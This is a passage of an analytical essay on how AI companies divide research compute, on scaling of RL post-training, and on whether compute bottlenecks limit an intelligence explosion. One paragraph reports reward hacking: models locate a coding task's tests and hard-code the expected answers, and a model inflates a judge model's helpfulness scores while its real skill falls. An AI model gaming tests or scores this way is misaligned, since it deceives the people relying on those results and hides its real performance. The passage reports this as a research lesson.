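The early part of a run predicted the rest well. In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest. For Llama 4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. These forecasts extend a run only two- or threefold, whereas the combined test on the example ladder has to predict a run with a hundred times its compute. Each forecast also covers only one model, so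 they don't show whether RL on a small model predicts RL on a large one. Three repeats of the same recipe put the uncertainty in the ceiling at about two percentage points.

In the first comparisons, which mostly ran for about 4,000 GPU-hours, several choices raised the ceiling. Using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. The extra precision helps because one program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and small rounding differences between the two can distort the updates. CISPO, a newer formula for turning scores into updates, also raised the ceiling substantially compared with an older one, DAPO. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but led to better final results.

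Other choices mainly affected speed. The most useful was letting some chips keep generating attempts while others updated the model, which reduced idle time. According to the team, the order of the problems and the way scores are averaged and normalised also mainly affected speed.

This division became less clear when the team removed one choice at a time from its finished recipe and trained each version for 16,000 GPU-hours. Most versions now reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, reduced B from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed the ceiling. The 32-bit fix, which had helped a lot at first, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place, but it still helped Scout. A company that dropped the fix after testing the smaller model would have made its large model worse. Scout also has a different architecture,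 though, so size may not be the reason.

Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) reports a similar pattern among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, where the larger ones started out better and generally learned more efficiently.

### Later tests

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, studied two kinds of fit for predicting performance later in training, a curve that levels off and a line that rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute. The accuracy of the predictions depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

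Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that nobody can reliably estimate the highest performance an RL run will reach, its ceiling, until the run is long enough to start levelling off. This weakens the case for choosing an RL recipe from short runs, because a recipe that improves slowly toward a high ceiling looks much like one that is just slow.

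Shen's team also tested whether pretraining predicts the results of RL. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, then trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL. When total compute was scarce, nearly all of it was best used for pretraining, because RL could not make up for weak pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Chess is narrow enough for tiny models to succeed fairly often, though they rarely solved the hardest puzzles, which the team left out of its overall scores. A billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

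The best training settings can also depend on how often the model solves the problems before RL begins. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours for RL on models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They compared easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, with hard ones, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. Two common methods, one that keeps a model's answers varied and one that stops it drifting far from its starting point, improved training on the easy problems but destabilised it on the hard ones.

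The same problem can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one, so settings copied from one to the other may be wrong even when the method is sound. Researchers could reduce this risk by giving the small model easier problems, so that both models succeed about equally often. But this won't make every task predictable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) uses small experiments to predict larger ones in RL more generally, but argues against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary RL tasks.

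In *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new pretraining recipe needed less than a tenth of the compute of its previous one. Its evidence for RL comes from Muse Spark itself. Meta calls large-scale RL "notoriously prone to instability" but says its new system improves smoothly and predictably, and it shows steady gains on Muse Spark. It may well have tested RL on smaller models too, but the announcement doesn't describe any such tests.

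### What RL does to the three views

RL experiments can use small runs, but they often need a large model, so the view that small models are enough needs amending. Greenblatt already counts small fine-tuning runs on a large model as small experiments. Researchers can sometimes start from an open model such as Qwen instead of pretraining their own. But careful RL tests take far more compute than the smallest pretraining tests. The example frontier run's 74 million GPU-hours would cover a million hour-long pretraining tests but only about 4,600 of the 16,000-GPU-hour runs that Khatri's team used to check its recipe, ignoring differences between chips. Automated researchers who worked mainly on RL would therefore run short of compute sooner.

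The reversals between fast and slow recipes, and the precision fix that mattered only for the larger model, support the view that choosing an RL recipe takes large runs. But a team can often check an RL recipe by extending a run it has already started, whereas a larger pretraining test usually means training a new model from scratch. None of these studies trained competing RL recipes on both small and frontier-scale models, so nobody outside the companies knows how often the best recipe changes with scale.

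Some lessons about RL also come only from frontier training, because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat. Douglas said that models sometimes track down the tests for a programming task and write the expected answers into their code. When DeepSeek used one model to score another's helpfulness, the scores kept rising while the second model's performance on programming contests fell. Training a model too weak to find such a loophole won't reveal it, so a company may first discover the problem in its best model. However, a company that scales up RL in stages gets several chances to find and fix such faults on the same base model, so its staff should learn faster than they could from a few pretraining runs a year.

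## How companies divide their compute, and what more of it would buy

Researchers disagree about how large an experiment has to be. Company accounts show how much compute goes to experiments of every size, though they don't directly resolve this disagreement. Estimates for one leading company and two smaller ones suggest that all three spent far more on research than on training the models they released.

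### The share that goes to final runs

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated for Epoch AI the share of each company's total research and development (R&D) compute spending that went to final training runs, the ones that directly produced its released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Everything else, as a multiple of final runs |
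|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |

MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final training run by dividing its FLOP by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rental price. A chip with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 25% of that peak, performs about 9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour. At $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. Companies pay for research some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to models released about a quarter later.

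The MiniMax figure is the least certain because it depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's. The 12% is a lower bound, because the total still includes the research behind those models.

The OpenAI estimate relies on press reports of documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, when figures for the last quarter were still projections. According to Epoch AI, the documents put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure to $2 billion, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs would be about 8%.

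GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million.

The remaining $4.5 billion includes basic research, test runs at various scales, de-risking runs, the generation of synthetic training data, and models that OpenAI trained but never released. If a company trains a full-size model and doesn't release it, none of the cost counts toward final runs. A low share for final runs therefore doesn't show that most research is small-scale.

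A company that copies the leaders should be able to skip some of the exploration and spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic says distilled Claude on a large scale, fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't clearly fit. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to support a conclusion.

### What $4.5 billion could buy

OpenAI had about $4.5 billion left for everything else, nine times its final-run budget. That is about 1.5 times what Sutskever's company, SSI, had raised in total by late 2025. It would pay for about 90 experiments at a tenth of the final-run budget ($50 million each), or about 9,000 at a thousandth ($500,000 each).

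The table shows three imaginary research programmes that each cost $4.5 billion.

| Cost of each experiment | Mostly large | Equal spending on each size | Mostly small |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the final-run budget ($50 million) | 80 | 30 | 3 |
| A hundredth ($5 million) | 80 | 300 | 30 |
| A thousandth ($500,000) | 200 | 3,000 | 8,400 |
| Share of money spent on near-frontier experiments | 98% | 67% | 7% |

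Nobody could tell these programmes apart using Epoch AI's totals. In the middle one, about 90% of the experiments are small, but two-thirds of the money goes to near-frontier experiments, so a researcher who counts experiments and a manager who counts chips would disagree about whether the programme is mainly small-scale.

The totals limit how many large tests a company can run. Comparing two recipes at the size of the example de-risking run takes 18% of a frontier run's compute, so nine frontier runs' worth of compute would be enough for 50 such comparisons a year if the company did no other research. That is far too few to check hundreds of candidate changes one at a time.

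The real limit is lower, because Denain and Wu measured dollars rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people debug code, restart failed jobs or wait between runs. If research used its chips half as efficiently as final training, the $4.5 billion would buy only four and a half times as much computation as the final runs used, enough for 45 experiments that each used a tenth as much as those runs.

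### Evidence on the mix of sizes

There is little public evidence about how companies divide their compute. OpenAI is known to have done several de-risking runs for GPT-4.5, so it spent some of the money on large tests, but nobody has published how much.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) describes a typical month at an imagined AI company. Most of the company's compute goes to one large training run. Teams share the rest, and each does about one small run a week after debugging its code in even smaller ones. The example is a sketch to support a forecast, and it seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's R&D spending.

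The conflict is smaller than it looks, because a training run can take up a large share of a company's research compute for a few months and still be a small part of the year's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If that grew at a steady rate, OpenAI had about 200,000 in mid-2024, when GPT-4.5 was probably training. About three-quarters of its compute spending that year went to R&D, which would correspond to about 150,000 of those chips. GPT-4.5 would then have used between a quarter and two-thirds of OpenAI's research chips while it trained.

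Companies almost certainly know how they divide their compute. Chan and colleagues think companies track it meticulously, because they have to plan budgets and reserve hardware months ahead. The researchers propose that companies report how much goes to pretraining, later training, experiments, evaluation and running AI agents internally. But they rate this information as highly sensitive, since rivals could use it to judge how productive a company's research is. Even their breakdown would put experiments of all sizes in one category.

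Denain and Wu hoped to learn more when OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed in October. But investors mainly want to know what a company spends, and a dollar total doesn't show whether the money paid for 80 large tests or 8,000 small ones.

### What ten times the compute would do

Sholto Douglas guessed in 2024 that ten times the compute would make the Gemini programme "maybe five times faster". In *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Patel described this as an "elasticity of 0.5".

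An *elasticity* measures how strongly one quantity responds to another in proportional terms. If the pace of progress is proportional to compute raised to the power e, then e is the elasticity. Douglas's guess implies that 10^e = 5, so e is about 0.7. Patel may have got 0.5 by dividing five by ten, but with that elasticity, ten times the compute would make the programme only 3.2 times as fast.

The correction matters more for labour. If doubling both compute and labour would exactly double the pace of progress, an elasticity of 0.7 for compute leaves 0.3 for labour, and 900 times as much labour would make progress 900^0.3, or about 7.7, times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 for each, progress would be 30 times as fast. Forethought's interviewees gave a range of 2 to 20 times for the same increase in labour, which includes 7.7 but not 30.

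Douglas was guessing, and added "or something like that", but his other comments in the interview fit a high value for compute. He described most labs as "somewhat compute bound", because there are always more experiments to run. He also wondered why Google couldn't put many more of its roughly 180,000 employees to work on Gemini, and answered that compute and *taste*, the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing, limited the team more than engineering labour did. Trenton Bricken, who studied the internals of models at Anthropic, said his own team did want more engineers, however.

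None of this shows that the extra compute would have to go to large experiments. Douglas said the best researchers he had seen could try experiments extremely quickly, and that speed "at smaller scales" sets researchers apart. A tenfold increase might help mainly because many researchers would no longer have to wait for small jobs to start.

Company staff do not appear to have published a comparable figure for a cut in compute. Outside forecasters have generally assumed a lower elasticity, of about 0.4 to 0.5, based partly on a survey of AI researchers. At an elasticity of 0.43, a company with a fifth of its present compute would progress half as fast, while at 0.7 it would progress a third as fast. Some forecasters have modelled a tenfold cut that affects experiments, automated researchers and final training. Their median estimate is that progress would be about six times slower, with an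 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If research compute also tripled and nothing else changed, progress would be 1.6 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.43 and 2.2 times as fast with an elasticity of 0.7.

### Whether labour can replace compute

Both calculations assume that the elasticity stays the same however far a company moves from its current mix of chips and researchers. That assumption may fail if AI systems supply vast amounts of research labour while the stock of chips stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily chips and research labour can substitute for each other.

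They used a *production function*, a formula for how much output a company gets from its inputs. Here the inputs are research compute and labour, and the output is research effort:

research effort = (γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

γ sets how important compute is relative to labour. σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily a company can make up for less of one input with more of the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are *substitutes*. Researchers short of chips could still make rapid progress by thinking harder about which experiments to run. When σ is below 1, they are *complements*, and a fixed amount of compute puts a ceiling on research effort however many researchers there are. At exactly 1 the formula becomes compute^γ × labour^(1−γ), which has no ceiling.

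The table shows what happens when labour grows 900-fold and compute stays the same, with γ at 0.5.

| σ | Research effort with 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.89 | 15 | about 325 |
| 1 | 30 | none |
| 2.58 | about 300 | none |

Whitfill and Wu asked whether AI research could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who then improve the algorithms further. If σ is above 1, this loop could keep accelerating progress, provided that good ideas don't become too hard to find. If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits research effort, and growth can keep accelerating only if each improvement makes the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could produce the same acceleration without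 AI.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company should respond by buying much more compute per employee if compute and researchers are good substitutes, but only a little more if they are complements. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that compute per employee rose about sixfold when wages doubled relative to the price of compute.

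Their other version changes what counts as an input. Instead of raw compute, the company needs near-frontier experiments, which use more compute as frontier runs grow. The number a company can afford is:

experiments = x × research compute / frontier training compute

The factor x is how far researchers can scale down their experiments. If a test at a thousandth of the frontier run's compute is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. In this version the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

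The answer reverses because the price of raw compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose the price of a given amount of compute falls to a tenth while frontier runs grow a hundredfold. An experiment at a tenth of frontier scale then costs ten times as much as before. In the companies' data, the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, yet the companies kept paying for compute, and the share of their research spending that went to wages fell. If they were buying raw compute, this looks like substitution of compute for labor. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, it looks like they needed those experiments despite the rising cost.

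### How far to trust the estimates

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the versions. The data are better for the raw compute version, but if that version were right, adding the size of frontier runs to the analysis should have made no difference, and it changed the estimate completely. They also warn that most of the variation comes from companies scaling up their training over time, which makes it hard to separate the effect of prices from the effects of everything else that grew.

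The research compute figures are a bigger problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments per company therefore never changes in their data, so the second estimate depends entirely on changes in staff numbers. They acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much.

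Wu's later work with Denain suggests that the ratio was far too low. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside final runs as on them, which is 27 times what a ratio of one to three implies. A constant error would not affect σ, because it would change every observation by the same proportion. But the multiples of 3.4 for MiniMax and 7.1 for Z.ai show that the ratio differs between companies, and it may well have changed over a decade too.

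Other checks leave the second estimate close to zero or below it. The first is less stable, falling to 1.49 with data from 2020 onward and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call these results qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1, the line between complements and substitutes. That may matter less in practice than it sounds, because with σ at 0.89 the ceiling in the table is so high that a company could speed up enormously before reaching it.

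Researchers who argue over small experiments are disagreeing about the factor x. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, so its size doesn't affect their estimate of σ. But if automated researchers learned to get reliable answers from experiments a tenth as large, x would rise tenfold, and the company could run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Better researchers could then get around the shortage of compute even if σ were zero. How far x can rise depends on whether small experiments still fail because of poor methods, such as badly tuned optimizers, or because some effects aren't present in small models.

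Douglas's guess doesn't settle the value of σ either, so we can't infer much from what a company would gain from more chips about what it would gain from many more AI researchers. If σ is 1, the guess implies that 900 times the labour would make progress 7.7 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, it implies that even unlimited labour would make progress only about 12% faster.

Economists have not since resolved this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiment compute as one of several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the conditions under which AI labour can replace human labour and leaves a full account of compute's role to future research.

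### Whether progress should already have slowed

Some sceptics of a rapid acceleration start from other industries. Economists have estimated that σ is about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If AI research is similar, software progress could never go more than about six times as fast on a fixed stock of compute. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, responded to this argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*

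One of Davidson's objections is that if experiments near frontier scale were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, and he sees no sign that it has. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that supply is enough for fewer such experiments now than it was ten years ago.

Critics replied that the world's total is the wrong measure, because each leading company's budget grew along with its runs. The number of experiments per company therefore need not have fallen. Suppose a company used to spend $1 million on a final run and now spends $100 million. If it always budgets an additional half of that amount for experiments, and each experiment costs a thousandth as much as the run, the budget covers 500 experiments in both cases.

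The critics conceded that the number of such experiments across the field may have fallen, since fewer organisations can afford frontier runs and they share less of what they learn. Part of Davidson's objection therefore still holds. For example, if ten labs once ran 500 experiments each and published the results, everyone could learn from 5,000, whereas two companies that each run 500 and keep the results secret can learn only from their own 500.

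Davidson answered that companies also seem to have scaled up their largest runs faster than their own compute. He thought that OpenAI's largest runs around 2015 used far less than a tenth of its compute and that this was no longer true, but he said he wasn't confident.

Recent figures for OpenAI favour Davidson's critics. Epoch AI estimates that the company's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In 2025 it grew about 4.5-fold while the share for R&D fell from roughly three-quarters to half, so compute for R&D about tripled. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. OpenAI could therefore run more near-frontier experiments at the end of 2025 than at the start. But these figures cover only a small part of the decade Davidson had in mind. Epoch AI has also suggested that OpenAI kept GPT-5 small because it lacked the compute to experiment on anything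 larger. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments limited the size of the model.

Frontier AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply grows, because that requires taking an ever larger share of it. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute still goes to uses other than frontier AI, so their share can still rise. Once it can't, companies will be able to keep enlarging their training runs only if data centre construction accelerates or they give up some near-frontier experiments. Davidson's test would then be much more informative than it is now.

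The two sides also disagreed about why frontier scale should matter. One side pointed out that companies still use transformers and mixtures of experts, which were discovered years ago on what are now tiny models. If only tests near the current frontier counted, those discoveries should be worthless. The other side replied that old gains accumulate, while each new one takes more resources to find. One participant, who didn't work at a frontier company, guessed that developers typically validate new algorithms with at least a hundredth of the final run's compute, the same fraction as the combined test on the example ladder.

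In a thought experiment from the same debate, a company's researchers think ten times more slowly than real ones, and its best scientist is only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If labour and near-frontier experiments were strict complements, this company would have more compute than it could use, and its staff would never ask for more. Real researchers do ask for more, so labour would have to have stopped being the limit somewhere between that company's level and today's, which would be a strange coincidence. Critics replied that coincidences happen, and that the demand for chips is direct evidence of what is scarce now.

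However, Douglas's guess makes the strict version hard to believe. If labour and experiments were useful only in fixed proportions, ten times the compute could make work on Gemini five times faster only if Google already had at least five times as many researchers as its chips could keep busy.
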